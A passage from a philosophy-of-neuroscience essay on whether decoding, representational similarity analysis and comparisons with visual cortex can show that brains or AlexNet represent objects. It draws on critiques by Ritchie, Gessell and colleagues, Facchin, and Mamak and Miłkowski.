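which means 84% correct. Other explanations involve V1's map of the visual field or the edges of the striped area. Even in this well-understood region, researchers don't know which of these the classifier uses. It may well not be what the brain uses.

Decoding accuracy can also be a poor guide to what an area does. In one fMRI study of motion, classifiers were right 86% of the time using V1 and 65% using the region around MT, although MT specialises in motion. Linking the decoded information to behaviour helps, but Ritchie and colleagues don't think a correlation is enough, since an area can carry information that the brain must reformat before using it. They prefer to test a model of how people make the decision. For example, if people decide by comparing activity with a boundary, they should respond faster when the activity is further from it, and two experiments found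 that they did.

The argument applies only partly to AlexNet. Nothing in the network corresponds to the accidental mix of neurons in a voxel. We also have the weights, so we know how its last layer uses the output of the layer before. For the 1,000 output categories, we can therefore use the network's own weighted sums instead of a classifier's. But if we train a probe to find "animal" in a middle layer, we face the same problem as with the brain.

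### Small things, living things and teddy bears

Gessell, Geib and De Brigard add four more problems in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*. They imagine a neuroscientist who trains a classifier on brain scans to tell whether a pictured thing is living or non-living. A colleague then notices that all the living things in the pictures are small and all the non-living things are large. The colleague's classifier for size works equally well on the same activity, so the classifiers' success doesn't show whether the activity represents life or size.

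This problem arises in real brain data. A well-known 2001 study found distinct patterns of activity for things such as bottles and chairs in the underside of the temporal and occipital lobes. Later studies found that activity there also varies with an object's real size and with whether it is animate. The problem applies equally to networks. Mehta and Bonner got a good match with human visual cortex by training a network on just three distinctions, including size.

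A new set of pictures could separate life from size, but Gessell and colleagues reply that some other property will always fit the data. They compare this to Quine's example of a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit parts". But if this kind of uncertainty ruled out representation, it would also cast doubt on whether our own words are about rabbits. The practical problem is more worrying, because researchers often haven't separated even obvious alternatives such as life and size.

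Their second problem concerns misrepresentation. If the classifier labels a cow "non-living", the brain may have misrepresented the cow, or it may have correctly registered that the cow is large. The person in the scanner may not have made a mistake, since the label came from the classifier. When AlexNet mislabels a picture, the wrong label is the network's own, but we still don't know which property of the picture, if any, its internal activity got wrong.

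The third problem arises because a classifier that separates cats from dogs ignores what they have in common. If it relies on how friendly the animal looks, it will classify a friendly teddy bear as a dog with high confidence, but its answer will be evenly split for a rabbit that looks halfway between friendly and aloof. An even split can mean that something resembles both categories or neither. AlexNet's softmax function creates a similar ambiguity. With only two categories, scores of 8 and 8 give each a probability of 50%, and so do scores of 0 and 0. Looking at the scores themselves may not help, because adding the same number to all of them changes neither the probabilities nor the training error.

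Finally, a classifier can fail even when the information is there. Gessell and colleagues estimate that an fMRI voxel 3 millimetres across contains about 630,000 neurons, so differences between those neurons can disappear in the average. Ritchie and colleagues describe macaque face patches where single neurons clearly carried information about whose face the monkey was viewing, but researchers could not recover it from fMRI data. AlexNet has no such limit on resolution, but a classifier can still fail if researchers choose the wrong pictures or make it too simple.

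Gessell and colleagues think solving these problems will require both interventions and better theories of what neurons do. They claim only that decoding can't establish that brains have representations, and don't deny that brains have them.

### Are there any maps to find?

Marco Facchin makes a stronger claim in *Neural Representations Unobserved*. He applies Gładziejewski's four conditions to single neurons, cortical maps and activation spaces, and concludes that none of them is a structural representation. He reads structural similarity strictly, requiring that a single vehicle have parts that correspond one-to-one to parts of its target, and that one relation among its parts consistently correspond to one relation in the target.

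A street map meets Facchin's requirement because all its streets are on the page at once. The patterns compared in a dissimilarity matrix never occur together. AlexNet produces its pattern for a dog, then its pattern for a wolf, and the distance between them isn't a relation between parts of either one. The same is true of IT when a monkey views one picture at a time. The requirement therefore excludes the kind of structure that RSA measures, in both networks and brains. But Shea's definition allows a relation among a set of vehicles, so someone who prefers that definition can reject the requirement.

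A feature map may be a better candidate. All its values exist at once, and each corresponds to a place in the image. The next layer's filters combine values from neighbouring places, so the network relies on this arrangement. If we changed which values the filters combined but kept each value tied to its own place, recognition would almost certainly collapse. This is close to the test Artiga adopts. But a feature map mirrors the layout of the image, not the relations between kinds of object. It also can't guide anything without an image, so it fails Gładziejewski's detachment condition.

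Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, reply to Facchin by looking at several correspondences together. They define a correspondence between two ways of classifying things, A and B, as a pair of functions. One, f^, takes the types in A to types in B, and the other, f_v, takes the individual things in B back to things in A. The match is complete if, for every type a and every thing b,

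f_v(b) is of type a if and only if b is of type f^(a).

In practice they allow partial matches. Their example is software that reads typewritten text, which relies on a correspondence between marks on the page and letters of the alphabet. If one letter is unreadable, some programs can work it out from the rest of the word.

Mamak and Miłkowski hold that a representational mechanism must also be able to evaluate its information, for instance by detecting a conflict between two sources. A typewriter responds to every keystroke but not to whether the sentence is true. They think RSA can detect networks of correspondences but can't fully describe a representational mechanism by itself.

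This requirement counts against AlexNet more than against the brain. AlexNet adds up evidence for and against each label, but signals pass through it only once, and after training it has no process that detects and corrects conflicts. The visual cortex has connections in both directions, so it could compare an early estimate with later information, but the resemblance between IT and AlexNet is not evidence that it does.

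### Does resemblance to the brain help?

The argument from resemblance assumes that activity in IT represents objects and that the network copies whatever makes this so. Someone who is 90% sure of the first premise, and 30% sure of the second if the first is true, should be only 27% sure that the network represents objects for this reason. Any other reasons to think it does would have to come from studying the network itself.

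The argument from brain comparisons can also become circular. Poldrack cites networks' success in predicting neural activity as evidence that the visual cortex recognises objects by means of representations. If we then cite the match with cortex as evidence that the networks represent objects, each claim depends on the other. The match can support a claim about one system only if we have independent evidence about the other.

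There is some evidence that activity in the visual cortex is representational. Stimulating MT changes which direction of motion a monkey reports, and silencing small parts of IT makes particular objects harder to tell apart. But this is mainly evidence that the brain uses the activity, and we can get the same kind of evidence for a network more directly by silencing its units. Comparing networks with the brain would add more if brain activity met conditions that are harder to test in a network, such as having a standard of correctness that people didn't supply.

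Activity in IT may represent a dog because the animal can remember dogs when none are present, or can discover that what it took for a dog was a fox. A match between AlexNet and IT is least likely to show that AlexNet shares these features, because the usual comparisons use activity recorded while an animal or a person looks at pictures. AlexNet could reproduce all of that activity exactly and still be unable to remember a dog or to find out that it was wrong about one.
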